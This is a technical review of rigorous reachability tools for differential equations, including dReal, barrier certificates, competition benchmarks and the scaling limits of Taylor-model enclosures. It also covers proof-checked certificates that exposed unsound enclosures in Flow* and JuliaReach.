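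A differential equation relates a starting state x₀, a duration t and an end state xₜ. If the solver has ranges for all three, it can use a validated integrator to narrow each one:

- Forward pruning encloses the end states that are reachable from x₀ within the range of durations.
- Time pruning discards durations for which this enclosure misses the range of xₜ.
- Backward pruning integrates x' = -f(x) from the end states and discards starting states that it does not reach.

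For example, take x' = -x with x₀ in [1, 2], and ask whether x can fall to 0.5 or below within one second. The initial ranges are t in [0, 1] and xₜ in [0, 0.5]. Forward integration gives end states in [0.367, 2], which reduces xₜ to [0.367, 0.5]. Even from x₀ = 1, the state needs 0.693 s to reach 0.5, so time pruning reduces t to [0.693, 1]. Backward integration shows that x₀ is at most 1.360. The solver has discarded most of the starting states and durations, and the remaining ranges contain real solutions. If the bad region had been x ≤ 0.3, forward pruning would have left nothing, and the solver would have returned unsat.

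Since the duration is a variable, the integrator has to enclose the states at all times in the duration's range, which it does in short time slices. The pseudocode in the 2013 paper stops before the last slice, so a program that followed it literally would lose solutions. The paper's mathematical definition covers the whole range.

The same formulas can express other problems, such as data fitting, where the unknowns are the parameters of the differential equation and the conditions require the trajectory to pass through the measurements. An unsat answer then proves that no parameters in the permitted range reproduce the data, which an ordinary fitting program can't prove.

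### dReach and a bounded number of jumps

dReach translates a hybrid system into such formulas. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, give each stretch of continuous motion its own starting state, end state, duration and mode. For k jumps, the formula states that

1. the first state is a permitted starting state
2. each stretch follows the differential equation of its mode
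3. a permitted jump connects each stretch to the next
4. the last stretch ends in a bad state.

dReach checks one formula for each number of jumps from 0 to k. Because the length of the last stretch is free, the bad state can occur at any moment. For the ball at 100 m/s and the thin wall, the formula requires 5 + 100t to lie in [5.4, 5.5] for some t in [0, 0.01]. Every t from 0.004 to 0.005 satisfies it, so the solver can't answer unsat.

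*δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal* (Zufferey, 2016) shows the input for a ball that falls from 10 m and bounces without losing energy. The user declares ranges for the height (0 to 20 m), the velocity (±100 m/s) and the duration (up to 10 s), and asks whether the ball can rise through 1 m at a speed of at least 1 m/s. With no bounce, the ball can only fall. With one bounce, it hits the floor at 14 m/s and passes 1 m on the way up at 13.3 m/s, so the solver finds a solution.

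An unsat answer covers only the chosen number of jumps, the maximum duration of each continuous stretch and the declared ranges. A proof for ten bounces does not cover the eleventh, and it would not rule out a bad state at 25 m, which is outside the declared range.

A mode's invariant must hold at every moment of a stretch, so the formula has to contain "for all times", which makes it harder to solve. If the motion depends on a disturbance that can vary over time, the formula would have to express that there is a whole trajectory satisfying the invariant throughout. Gao, Kong and colleagues conjecture that ordinary formulas about numbers can't express this in general. They assume instead that, at each moment, either all motions from the same state satisfy the invariant or none do.

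### What the theorems promise

Gao, Avigad and Clarke prove that a delta-complete algorithm exists for every positive rational δ if the variables have bounded ranges and the functions are computable. A function is computable if a program can approximate its value to any requested precision. Polynomials, exponentials, sines and the solutions of Lipschitz continuous differential equations are all computable. Computable functions are continuous, so the formula has to represent a rigid impact as a discrete jump.

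Their proof rewrites every condition as an equation f = 0 and uses a grid fine enough that each f changes by less than δ/4 between any point in the range and the nearest grid point. The algorithm evaluates each f at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If all the computed values at some grid point are below δ/2 in absolute value, the true values there are below 5δ/8, so delta-sat is correct. Otherwise, at every grid point some f has a true absolute value of at least 3δ/8. That f changes by less than δ/4 between the grid point and the points closest to it, so it can't be zero at any of them, and the original formula has no solution.

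This proves that an algorithm exists but does not give a practical one. For x² on [-1, 1] with δ = 0.001, the grid has about 16,000 points. With ten such variables, it would have about 10⁴² points. Pruning is meant to avoid most of this work.

The complexity theorems describe the worst case. With functions such as exponentials and sines, the problem is NP-complete, like Boolean satisfiability. A correct guess is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one quickly. With Lipschitz continuous differential equations, the problem can be PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is harder. Both results assume a fixed collection of functions and a common bound on the variables. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) extends the existence result to formulas that mix "there exists" and "for all" in any order, as long as every variable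 has a bounded range.

### The experiments with hundreds of equations

In 2013, Gao, Kong and Clarke reported that dReal had solved a formula with 280 nonlinear differential equations and 616 variables. The formula came from a model of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and covered 55 jumps. It is much larger than the systems in the earlier comparisons of flowpipe tools, but its equations form 56 successive systems of five, which affect each other only through the states at the jumps.

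The five equations are also only partly coupled. The model has four state variables, and the fifth equation is probably a clock. In the mode shown in the paper, two of the four variables decay exponentially, independently of the others, and only the remaining two influence each other. The integrator therefore never had to enclose more than a few interacting variables at a time.

The table gives this result and three unsat answers. The quadcopter is from the 2014 paper and the others are from 2013.

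| Model | Jumps | Equations in total | Equations per stretch | Answer | Seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Atrial fibrillation | 55 | 280 | 5 | delta-sat | 19,990 |
| Electronic oscillator | 11 | 72 | 6 | unsat | 7.8 |
| Bouncing ball with drag | 40 | 82 | 2 | unsat | 0.3 |
| Quadcopter | 3 | 68 | 17 | unsat | 2.8 |

dReal took five and a half hours on the largest formula and returned delta-sat. This shows that it can find a candidate trajectory through many jumps, but not that it can prove safety at this size. The quadcopter is the most strongly coupled of the four, and an unsat answer for its 17 equations is impressive. But a short running time can also mean that the conditions contradict each other before the solver integrates very far.

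The 2014 paper also reports a failure on a system with only three variables and quadratic terms. dReach did not finish in a reasonable time because the enclosures from its integrator, CAPD, grew out of control, whereas Flow* produced tight ones. The system has a stable equilibrium at (2, -2, 1), so nearby trajectories converge, and the enclosures' growth there can't come from the trajectories moving apart. Gao, Kong and colleagues note that their method could use any other integrator in place of CAPD.

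### What current releases support

dReal3, the version of dReal that Zufferey presented in 2016, accepted differential equations directly, in a non-standard extension of the usual input language, and used CAPD to enclose their solutions. The current version, dReal4, appears to lack this feature. The installation instructions for dReal 4.21.06.2 list IBEX, a library for interval constraints, but not CAPD, and none of the command-line options concerns differential equations.

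Development also seems to have slowed. dReal's Python package has prebuilt binaries only for Python 3.6 to 3.9, and Python 3.9 dates from 2020. A user who wants dReal to reason about trajectories has to install the older version or compute the enclosures with another tool.

### Checking certificates without integration

Researchers now mainly use dReal to check certificates, which prove a property of all trajectories without computing any of them. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at least 0 on all starting states and below 0 on all bad states. If B increases along the flow wherever B = 0, it can't become negative along a trajectory, so no trajectory reaches a bad state. The check uses only f, B and the derivatives of B, so it has no time steps and no truncation error, but someone has to find B first.

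Each condition must hold for all states. The user negates it and uses dReal to search for a state that violates it. An answer of unsat proves the condition.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, work through a two-variable control system whose equations contain cos x₁. The starting states lie within 0.6 of the origin, and the bad states form a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). A language model proposed a controller and the barrier

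B = 1 - x₁² - x₂²,

which is zero on the circle of radius 1. The solvers Z3 and cvc5 quickly proved that B has the right sign on the starting and bad states and that the controller stays within its limits. The last condition, that B increases on the circle, was harder. Z3 does not support the cosine, cvc5 ran out of time after 30 seconds, and dReal could not take the query because the variables had no finite bounds. The program then passed the condition to Lean, a proof language in which a small trusted program checks every step, and the language model found a proof on its third attempt.

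The bounds were missing partly because of how the question was encoded. Both variables lie between -1 and 1 on the circle, so a user could add these bounds without changing the question. The Lean proof shows that B increases at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle, far above the tolerance of 0.001, so a delta-complete solver would have to answer unsat.

Checking a Lyapunov function V, which proves stability, raises a problem that a smaller δ doesn't fix. V must be positive and decreasing everywhere except at the equilibrium, where both V and its rate of change are zero. For x' = -x and V = x², the rate of change is -2x². A violation would be a nonzero x with -2x² ≥ 0. None exists, but the weakened condition -2x² ≥ -δ holds for every x close enough to zero, so dReal may return delta-sat however small δ is.

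The usual remedy is to leave out a small region around the equilibrium. With |x| ≥ 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the solver must return unsat. The proof shows that trajectories approach the excluded region, but not that they converge to the equilibrium. This may be enough for a safety question.

### Searching for a certificate

A solver can also search for the certificate. The formula is then true when some choice of coefficients makes the conditions hold for all states. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018) defines delta-completeness for formulas of this kind, and dReal4 has options for them.

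Here delta-sat is the answer the user wants, but the tolerance allows the solver to return a solution that violates the original condition. Suppose the task is to find a number c in [0, 1] such that c - x(1 - x) ≥ 0 for all x in [0, 1]. The smallest correct c is 0.25. With δ = 0.001, the solver may return c = 0.2495, which violates the condition at x = 0.5.

The user can avoid this by requiring a margin of δ. The condition c - x(1 - x) ≥ 0.001 then weakens to c - x(1 - x) ≥ 0, which is the condition the user wants. Alternatively, the user can fix the coefficients the solver found, search for a violating state in a separate query, and accept the certificate only if that query returns unsat.

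### Limits in recent results

Cao and colleagues tested their program on 105 systems, 25 of which have at least five state variables, and it proved certificates for 81. To compare methods of proof, they gave those 81 certificates to four SMT solvers, including dReal with δ = 0.001, and allowed 15 minutes per condition. Together, the solvers verified all 41 certificates for polynomial systems but only 18 of the 40 for non-polynomial systems, which contain functions such as sines and exponentials. The extra time hardly helped, since the solvers verified 58 of these 59 certificates with a limit of 30 seconds per condition.

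The main run also gives a rare count of dReal's false alarms. Of the 296 conditions, the solvers proved 253, 8 ended in delta-sat, 13 ran out of time, and the rest went to Lean without an SMT attempt. Lean later proved all 8 delta-sat conditions, so none had a real violation. But when Cao and colleagues used Lean alone, it averaged about ten minutes per certificate it verified, compared with four seconds for the SMT solvers.

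The same tests show that slightly relaxing the conditions can affect whether a certificate passes. Five earlier tools verified 19 of the 51 systems that at least one of them supports. Some of these tools accept a numerical tolerance or exclude a region around the equilibrium. When Cao and colleagues rechecked the tools' certificates under the exact conditions, only 11 passed. The checks on four of the others returned delta-sat, which doesn't establish whether those certificates are wrong.

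Neural networks also add to the running time. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) splits a barrier network into regions on which it is linear. For nonlinear systems, it calls dReal when numerical optimization has not found a violation. Whenever dReal was called, it took longer than the optimization, but listing the regions took longer than either.

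## How much time and precision do enclosures cost as systems grow?

The largest formula that dReal solved contained 280 equations, but only a few variables influenced each other at any moment. The number of equations alone is therefore a poor guide to how much time an enclosure takes or how much precision it loses. For a nonlinear system, both also depend on the size of the starting set, the curvature of the equations, the speed of the fastest process and the length of the run.

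### What makes an enclosure expensive

Taylor models show the effect of dimension most directly. The coefficient formula from the discussion of Flow*, with time counted as an extra variable, gives these maximum numbers for a single polynomial:

| Degree | Coefficients, 6 state variables | Coefficients, 30 state variables |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 36 | 528 |
| 4 | 330 | 52,360 |
| 6 | 1,716 | 2,324,784 |
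| 8 | 6,435 | 61,523,748 |

The solver stores one such polynomial for each state variable and multiplies polynomials many times per step. If it skips terms above degree 4, multiplying two polynomials of degree 4 takes 3,060 coefficient multiplications for six state variables and 720,720 for thirty.

JuliaReach avoids most of this growth by using a higher order in time but only first order in the starting state. Its developers chose this setting for all the 2026 competition runs that Geretti and colleagues describe. With thirty variables and order five in time, each polynomial has 186 coefficients. But the polynomial part of the set cannot curve, so all the curvature is included in the remainder, where the excess grows roughly with the square of the set's width.

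A longer run needs more steps and, in a chaotic system such as Lorenz's, a more precise start. Stiffness adds steps too.

### The price of splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set reduces the effect of curvature, but halving the range of every variable gives 2ⁿ boxes for n variables. That is 64 for six variables, 4,096 for twelve and 69 billion for thirty-six. Developers therefore try to split only where it helps most. For one five-variable benchmark, CORA needed just 13 pieces.

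Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, derive a bound on the number of boxes that their solver needs for a given precision. It is roughly

(2w·e^(μH)/ε)ⁿ,

where w is the width of the starting box, H is the time horizon, μ bounds the logarithmic norm along the way, and ε is the permitted excess in each coordinate. The whole fraction is raised to the power n, so halving ε can multiply the number of boxes by 2ⁿ. For a starting box 0.2 wide, a precision of 0.01 and growth by a factor of e, the bound is about 12,000 boxes for two variables and 1.7 trillion for six.

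### An algorithm that always halts

Most validated solvers never return to a step once they have accepted it. If the final enclosure is too wide, the user has to choose new settings and start again. Zhang and Yap quote a verdict on AWA from more than thirty years ago, that it could serve "a sufficiently expert user" who selected the step size, the order and the type of set. Their own solver needs only the equation, the starting box, the horizon and ε. It keeps a record of every step, which they call a scaffold, and works as follows:

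1. It takes ordinary two-stage steps until it reaches the horizon.
2. If the end enclosure is too wide, it goes back to the beginning and divides the steps into shorter ones.
3. Once these are short enough, it replaces the usual enclosure with a tube around a path computed by Euler's method. A theorem based on the logarithmic norm guarantees that the path stays within a chosen distance δ of the true solution.
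4. If the starting box itself is too wide for the target, it halves the range of every variable and treats the 2ⁿ pieces separately.

The proof that this halts rests on a bound for the half-width of the end enclosure,

e^(μH)·(r + mδ),

where r is the half-width of the starting box and m is the number of original steps. The solver can make both r and δ as small as it likes while m stays fixed, so the enclosure eventually meets any target. The proof assumes that every solution exists up to the horizon. Zhang and Yap know of no general method for deciding this in advance. It also assumes unlimited precision, whereas the current program uses ordinary machine numbers and so can't reach an arbitrarily small ε.

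Euler's method needs very short steps to produce a narrow tube. In one test on the Van der Pol oscillator, keeping the path within 0.001 of the solution required steps of about 0.00004. Zhang and Yap later replaced the Euler path with a Taylor polynomial, and a third-order polynomial allowed steps of 0.011.

With this improvement, the solver enclosed the two-variable Van der Pol oscillator up to time 2 at a precision of 0.01, from a starting box 0.2 wide. The run took 34 seconds and produced about 4,100 boxes, equivalent to cutting each variable's range into 64 pieces. If a six-variable system needed the same subdivision, it would have 69 billion boxes and take 18 years at the same time per box.

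The new solver performs well when a user can accept lower precision. With ε = 1, it enclosed a predator–prey model up to time 4 with an uncertainty of ±0.40 in the prey, compared with ±3.38 for CAPD. By time 5.5, the new solver still returned a usable enclosure, while CAPD and VNODE-LP did not. Part of this advantage comes from splitting the starting box, which the other two programs had to process whole. CAPD was faster on the run to time 4, taking 0.02 seconds against the new solver's 0.13.

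Enclosing only the surface of the starting box can save work. Trajectories never cross, so points that start on the surface of the box stay on the surface of the set it evolves into. The solver can enclose the trajectories from each face and then fill in the interior without solving any more equations. This reduced the time from 1.22 to 0.13 seconds on a two-variable model of a nerve cell, but increased it from 4 to 12.6 seconds on the three-variable Lorenz system. The saving also shrinks as the dimension grows. A six-dimensional box has twelve faces, so with 64 pieces per variable, the surface needs about a fifth as many boxes as the full set.

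### Nonlinear systems in the competition

The annual competition shows how well the established tools perform when their developers prepare them for a known problem. The table gives running times in seconds from Geretti and colleagues, with the 2025 result first and the 2026 result second.

| Tool | Laub–Loomis, ±0.01 | Laub–Loomis, ±0.1 | Coupled Van der Pol | Robertson, mildest | Robertson, stiffest |
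|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ariadne | 35 / 24 | 305 / 299 | Did not finish | 110 / 111 | 612 / 594 |
| CORA | 9.1 / 9.3 | 242 / 248 | 526 / 571 | 138 / 151 | 321 / 310 |
| DynIbex | 12 / 12 | 1,942 / 1,820 | 990 / 1,028 | 522 / 831 | 6,287 / 6,432 |
| JuliaReach | 5.5 / 1.1 | 5.1 / 0.9 | 1.5 / 0.4 | 69 / 25 | 3,810 / 217 |

The Laub–Loomis model describes enzyme activity with seven variables, and the competition runs it for 20 time units from starting boxes of different sizes. A box ten times as wide made CORA about 27 times slower, because its developers had to switch from conservative linearization to the method that keeps quadratic terms. DynIbex became about 150 times slower after its developers split the starting box 64 times.

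The slower runs were not more precise. All trajectories approach an equilibrium, so the true set shrinks. One variable starts with a range of 0.2, and JuliaReach enclosed its final value to within 0.031. DynIbex's final interval was 2.07 wide, about ten times the starting range. Its enclosure was still narrow enough during the run to prove the safety property, which requires this variable to stay below 5.

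The coupled Van der Pol benchmark has only five variables, including an unknown constant b between 1 and 3 that sets the strength of the coupling. It proved harder than Laub–Loomis for every tool except JuliaReach, which was the only tool to handle it properly, according to the 2025 report. CORA needed the two artificial guards described earlier and the split into 13 pieces. DynIbex ran 363 simulations, starting from five sets in which one variable took an extreme value. A five-dimensional box has ten faces, so these five sets do not cover its whole surface.

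PRoTECT, a Python tool that entered in 2026, searches for barrier certificates by optimization and needs no time steps. It took 338 seconds on the Van der Pol benchmark, but its certificate is valid only within a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁷. On Laub–Loomis it took 4.4 seconds and proved safety for all future time, which is more than the benchmark requires.

### A stiff reaction and a half-second proof

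The Robertson reaction has only three variables, the concentrations x, y and z:

x' = -αx + βyz

y' = αx - βyz - γy²

z' = γy².

The competition sets α = 0.4 and tests three pairs of values for β and γ. Each run covers 40 simulated seconds. In 2025, the four tools in the table took between 69 and 6,287 seconds, and DynIbex needed 147,066 steps for the stiffest version, with β = 10³ and γ = 10⁷.

The equations explain this number fairly well. Shortly after the start, y is about 0.0002, and small deviations in it decay at a rate of βz + 2γy, or about 4,000 per second. Later the rate falls to roughly 1,000. If no step can be longer than the inverse of this rate, the run needs between 40,000 and 160,000 steps. Ariadne's count, 123,675, is also in this range. CORA took only 25,960 steps, probably because it solves the linearized equations directly and its step size depends mainly on what the linearization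 leaves out.

In one year, JuliaReach cut its time for the stiffest version from 3,810 to 217 seconds, even though its step count rose from 71,117 to 320,181. Its developers credit the rewritten libraries and better settings. Enclosures of small stiff systems can therefore still become much faster to compute, even without a new way around the step limit.

The competition requires each tool to enclose x + y + z at the end to within 10⁻⁵. A proof can establish the sum exactly without integration, because the three right-hand sides add to zero and the sum therefore never changes. KeYmaera X proved this in 0.5 seconds in 2025, for every value of α, β and γ and for all time. The proof does not bound the individual concentrations, so it can't replace an enclosure if the safety requirement concerns y alone. But it is a reason to look for conserved quantities before computing 100,000 steps.

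### How much the results depend on experts

Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, note that participants usually know every benchmark in advance and can fine-tune their tools, while outside users tend to use default settings. For the Robertson reaction, DynIbex's developers chose a different precision for each version, between 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. JuliaReach's developers changed its tolerance during the two stiffer runs, at 21 seconds in one and 16 in the other. The published times exclude the failed attempts it took to find such settings.

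The linear *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) shows that the category has started testing tools on secret problems, using six randomly generated systems with 10 to 5,000 variables. CORA solved all six automatically, each in under a minute. JuliaReach solved the systems with 10 and 50 variables in less than 15 seconds but none with 500 or more. These systems are fairly easy because every component decays at a rate between 1 and 5, so earlier uncertainty shrinks quickly. The nonlinear category has no secret problems yet.

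### Why linear systems are so much easier

The same report includes a model of a metal beam fixed at one end and pulled at the other. The model divides the beam into nodes and tracks each node's displacement and velocity, which gives between 200 and 2,000 variables. When the force was unknown but constant, CORA took 0.28 seconds for 200 variables and 37 seconds for 2,000. JuliaReach took 0.05 and 3.7 seconds.

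A linear system x' = Ax has the solution

x(t) = e^(At)·x(0).

In a linear system, the matrix e^(At) does not depend on the starting state, so the solver can compute it once for a given step size and apply it to every point, generator and step. A wide starting set therefore takes no more computation than a narrow one. The equations also have no curvature, so the solver does not need to bound a Lagrange remainder or split the starting set. In a nonlinear system, the matrix of derivatives changes with the state, so the solver has to enclose it again at each step.

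Linearity also lets the solver compute only the quantity that the safety requirement mentions. The largest linear benchmark that any tool solved is a heated block with 125,000 mesh points, and the question concerns only the temperature at its centre. Let c be the vector that selects this temperature. Then

c·e^(At)x(0) = (e^(Aᵀt)c)·x(0),

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. The solver has to follow a single vector of 125,000 numbers and find its largest product with the starting set. It never has to represent a set in 125,000 dimensions.

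Each mesh point exchanges heat with at most six neighbours, so almost all entries of A are zero. Krylov methods exploit this by approximating e^(Aᵀt)c from repeated matrix-vector products. JuliaReach's version used a subspace of only 131 dimensions. CORA solved the problem in 1,193 seconds. Neither tool solved the version with a million points, for which a full matrix would take up eight terabytes.

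Time-varying inputs remove part of the advantage. If the force on the 2,000-variable beam can change at any moment by up to 1%, CORA's time rises from 37 to 68 seconds, and JuliaReach's rises from 3.7 to 869 seconds. JuliaReach had to shorten its steps from about a millionth of a second to a billionth to keep its enclosure tight enough.

These proofs cover the mesh equations, which only approximate the flow of heat through a solid block. The highest temperature at the centre is 0.0297 with 1,000 mesh points, 0.0116 with 125,000 and 0.0101 with a million. Even a perfect enclosure of the coarsest model would give a temperature nearly three times that of the finest. An optimizer could exploit errors from the mesh just as it exploits errors from time-stepping, and enclosing the trajectory does not prevent this.

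### Attempts to scale nonlinear enclosures

Decomposition, as in Flow*, loses the dependencies between variables in different groups. CORA's developers found a compromise for the competition's power grid, which has 15 state variables and 27 additional algebraic equations. They used two subsystems to bound the linearization error but enclosed the states of the whole grid together. The run took 299 seconds to cover five seconds of simulated time. DynIbex covered only the first half second of simulated time.

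Mixed monotonicity avoids polynomials and large matrices altogether. The method stores only the lower and upper end of each variable's range and finds an equation for how each end moves. For the oscillator x' = v, v' = -x, the four ends satisfy

x_low' = v_low, x_high' = v_high, v_low' = -x_high, v_high' = -x_low.

The velocity v falls fastest when x is largest, so the lower bound on v depends on the upper bound on x. A system with n variables needs only 2n equations, one for each bound, and the solver follows a single trajectory of this larger system.

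However, the result is still an upright box. Subtracting the equations shows that equal widths of x and v grow like e^t, which is the full wrapping effect. The method works much better for systems in which an increase in one variable never slows the growth of another. Both ends then follow true trajectories, and the box is as small as possible.

*PIRK* (Devonport, Khaled and colleagues, 2020) uses mixed monotonicity and similar methods on parallel computers. It computed bounds for a traffic network with four billion variables in 44.7 minutes on a 96-core machine. But the published algorithm integrates the bounds with an ordinary fourth-order Runge–Kutta method without adding a margin for its truncation error. The result is therefore not strictly an enclosure, and an agent could still exploit the error from the time steps.

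Graphics processors (GPUs) make splitting faster because they can handle many boxes at once. In *immrax*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) enclosed 625 pieces of a vehicle model's starting set in less than ten times the time that one piece took on an ordinary processor. That is a speedup of more than 60 times per piece, enough to offset halving the ranges of about six variables once. The test used an ordinary Runge–Kutta method for the integration.

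Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, adapted Taylor models to GPUs. Their version keeps only the linear terms in the starting state and, optionally, the products of these terms with time. Storage therefore grows with the square of the dimension, and every operation has a fixed size, which suits the hardware. Enclosing one quadrotor with 12 variables took 0.14 seconds. Enclosing six, with 72 variables and springs pulling them towards the centre of the group, took 0.20 seconds. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of 100,000 sampled trajectories, a good result given that the samples underestimate the true ranges.

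The method did less well on a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. The enclosure of the hand's position was 1.8 times as wide as the sampled range in one direction and 2.0 times in the other. Cutting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced these factors only to 1.5 and 1.4. The controller sets the joint accelerations directly, so the model leaves out the forces between the joints that make a real arm harder to enclose.

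### The distance to a simulated robot

The twelve-joint quadruped mentioned earlier has 36 state variables. If its simulator advances in steps of 0.005 seconds, a 20-second episode has 4,000 steps. The table compares these figures with some of the larger or longer runs.

| System | Equations | State variables | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robertson reaction, stiffest version (CORA) | Nonlinear | 3 | 25,960 | 310 |
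| Power grid (CORA) | Nonlinear | 15 | about 570 | 299 |
| Ten-joint arm (Shen and Chou) | Nonlinear | 40 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Six quadrotors (Shen and Chou) | Nonlinear | 72 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Quadruped, one episode | Nonlinear, with contacts | 36 | 4,000 | No result known |

The number of variables alone no longer rules out computing enclosures for a robot of this size. A general Taylor model of degree 4 would need up to 101,270 coefficients for each of the 36 variables, but the linear version needs only a few dozen. At the speed of the quadrotor test, 4,000 steps would take about eight seconds.

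Keeping the enclosure narrow for that long is harder. Shen and Chou also enclosed a quadrotor with a neural-network controller over runs five times their standard length, and 42% of the enclosures became infinitely large. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles reduced this to 24%. The remaining enclosures still had about six times the volume of the sampled sets. None of these runs included contact. A walking quadruped would land dozens of times in 20 seconds, and those landings would add branching.

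## Can the enclosure tools themselves be trusted?

An enclosure is a proof only if the program that computed it carried out its method correctly. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and Smale’s 14th Problem*, reports that other researchers had found bugs in supposedly rigorous solvers and in the first versions of Tucker's program for the Lorenz attractor. In November 2026, a direct test of three current tools found that two can return enclosures that do not contain the true solution.

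### How a sound method becomes an unsound program

Interval arithmetic relies on outward rounding, but processors normally round to the nearest number. Many programs therefore change the processor's rounding setting, which affects all later operations. If another library resets it, the program keeps running without warning and its intervals can become too narrow.

Compilers often assume that the rounding mode never changes. To add two numbers a and b, an interval program computes a + b twice, once rounded down and once rounded up. A compiler that treats the two sums as identical may compute only one and use it for both ends of the interval. That interval has zero width and usually misses the true sum.

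A program can introduce an error when it reads a constant, before it takes the first integration step. The Robertson reaction has a coefficient of 0.4, which has no exact binary form. The nearest double-precision number is too large by about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a program that uses this number encloses the solutions of a slightly different equation. It should use a narrow interval containing 0.4 instead.

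A Taylor-model program can also lose part of a remainder. For |x| ≤ 0.1, the square of 1 + x is 1 + 2x plus a remainder in [0, 0.01]. If the program drops the x² term without adding this interval, it gets 1.2 at x = 0.1, although the true value is 1.21.

Finally, a program may skip the Picard containment test or ignore its result. In the earlier example with x' = x², a program that kept the rejected remainder of ±0.01 would return a wrong enclosure. The same can happen if a program changes the polynomial after a successful test without repeating it.

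A program that implements its algorithm correctly is still unsound if the underlying mathematics is wrong, as the original shrink-wrapping theorem was. Ordinary testing can easily miss any of these errors, because most enclosures are wider than necessary, so the true solution may stay inside despite the error.

### A certificate for every step

In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Long Qian and André Platzer leave the solver unchanged and check its output. Programs that solve large logic puzzles already work this way. The solver can be fast and complicated because a smaller, verified program checks the proof it must produce.

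Qian and Platzer's certificates contain a preconditioned Taylor model for each time step. They also list the sets on which its inner and outer models have to be valid. The checker then verifies four things:

1. The two models fit together and cover every starting state of the step.
2. The outer model passes the Picard containment test with a small margin.
3. Every state at the end of the step lies in the starting set of the next step.
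4. Every state in the enclosures satisfies the safety condition.

The first check is easy to get wrong. In Ariadne's certificate for the Van der Pol oscillator, the outer model is valid only for coordinates between -1 and 1. The inner model consists of a polynomial and a remainder of ±3.2 × 10⁻⁷, so Ariadne first shrinks the polynomial by the same amount. Otherwise, some values would fall just outside the interval from -1 to 1.

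The certificates correspond to proofs in differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X. The usual justification of the Picard test relies on fixed points, but this logic has no axiom about them, so Qian and Platzer use a different argument. If the solution starts inside the claimed enclosure, and must be strictly inside as long as it has not left, then it can never reach the boundary, so it can't leave. They prove that every certificate that passes the test with a margin has a proof in this logic.

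They built two checkers. The first constructs the full proof in KeYmaera X and took 459 seconds for the first ten steps of the mildest Robertson problem. At that rate, all 10,001 steps would take more than five days. The second is a compiled Lean 4 program, which checked the whole certificate in 103 seconds. Lean has verified a theorem that if this program accepts any certificate for a safety statement, the statement is true.

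### Seventeen certificates from three tools

Qian and Platzer took ten problems with polynomial equations from the annual competition and obtained certificates for eight. Ariadne provided eight certificates, JuliaReach five and Flow* four. The Lean checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from JuliaReach and Flow*.

| Problem | Ariadne's steps | Certificate size, MiB | Checking time, seconds | Tools with rejected certificates |
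|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Van der Pol | 372 | 5.7 | 16 | Flow* |
| Coupled Van der Pol | 1,427 | 229 | 399 | Flow*, JuliaReach |
| Laub–Loomis, ±0.01 | 217 | 16 | 31 | Flow*, JuliaReach |
| Laub–Loomis, ±0.05 | 375 | 77 | 138 | JuliaReach |
| Laub–Loomis, ±0.1 | 329 | 163 | 586 | Flow*, JuliaReach |
| Robertson, mildest | 10,001 | 61 | 103 | JuliaReach |
| Robertson, middle | 66,147 | 421 | 759 | None submitted |
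| Robertson, stiffest | 134,888 | 767 | 1,833 | None submitted |

Checking took about 1.3 times as long as Ariadne had needed in the 2026 competition for the smallest Laub–Loomis box, and about twice as long for the largest. The settings were the same, but the hardware was different.

A rejection does not prove that an enclosure is wrong. In the earlier example x' = x², the exact range of the solution during a step failed the simple containment test, although it contains the solution. An error in exporting the certificate could also cause a rejection. But eight of the nine rejected certificates failed at the first step, and Qian and Platzer know of no other argument that would justify these enclosures. Qian and Platzer chose the Flow* settings themselves, but four of the five JuliaReach certificates used settings from the competition, so the settings are unlikely to explain every rejection.

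### Two enclosures that miss the solution

The rejections led Qian and Platzer to find problems in the implementations, which they used to construct two direct failures. Both use x' = x², whose exact solution is x₀/(1 - x₀t), and neither involves exporting a certificate or changing the tool's code.

The Flow* test used starting values from 7/8 to 9/8, Taylor models of order 2, and a single step of 1/1024. Flow* returned an upper bound of about 1.12623719 for the whole step. The solution from 9/8 reaches 1.12623732 just before the end, about 1.31 × 10⁻⁷ above the bound. The test then checked whether x stays below a limit of about 1.12623727. Flow* reported SAFE, although the same solution exceeds the limit.

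For JuliaReach, they called its validated integrator directly, starting from x = 1 and running to t = 1/8. The order was 3 in time and 2 in the starting state, with an absolute tolerance of 10⁻³. The integrator completed five steps without a validation warning and returned the interval

[1.14285534, 1.14285536].

The exact value, 8/7 (about 1.14285714), lies about 1.78 × 10⁻⁶ above the interval. That distance is about 76 times the interval's width, so a user who judged accuracy by the width would greatly underestimate the error.

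These programs return proofs, and here the proofs are wrong on one of the simplest nonlinear equations, though errors of this size would be good for an ordinary solver. Both examples use low orders, at which mishandled terms tend to be larger, so they don't show how large the errors are in typical use. The results apply to the versions tested, a particular revision of Flow* and version 0.10.2 of JuliaReach's package TaylorModels.jl.

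### What the checker itself trusts

The Lean checker avoids many of the mistakes listed above because its arithmetic comes with proofs. It uses a Lean library that George, Adkisson and Anandkumar (2026) describe in *FloatLib*. They prove that the library's fast routines return exactly the specified results, and that the directed-rounding versions give valid lower and upper bounds. They also ran more than 102 million tests with an independent test program and found no differences.

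The proofs are about functions written in Lean, but the computer runs machine code compiled from them. George and colleagues state that execution relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, and that they do not verify the processor's instructions. Lean records this extra assumption whenever it accepts the checker's result. A compiler bug could still produce a false proof, but only if it made this particular check succeed when it should fail.

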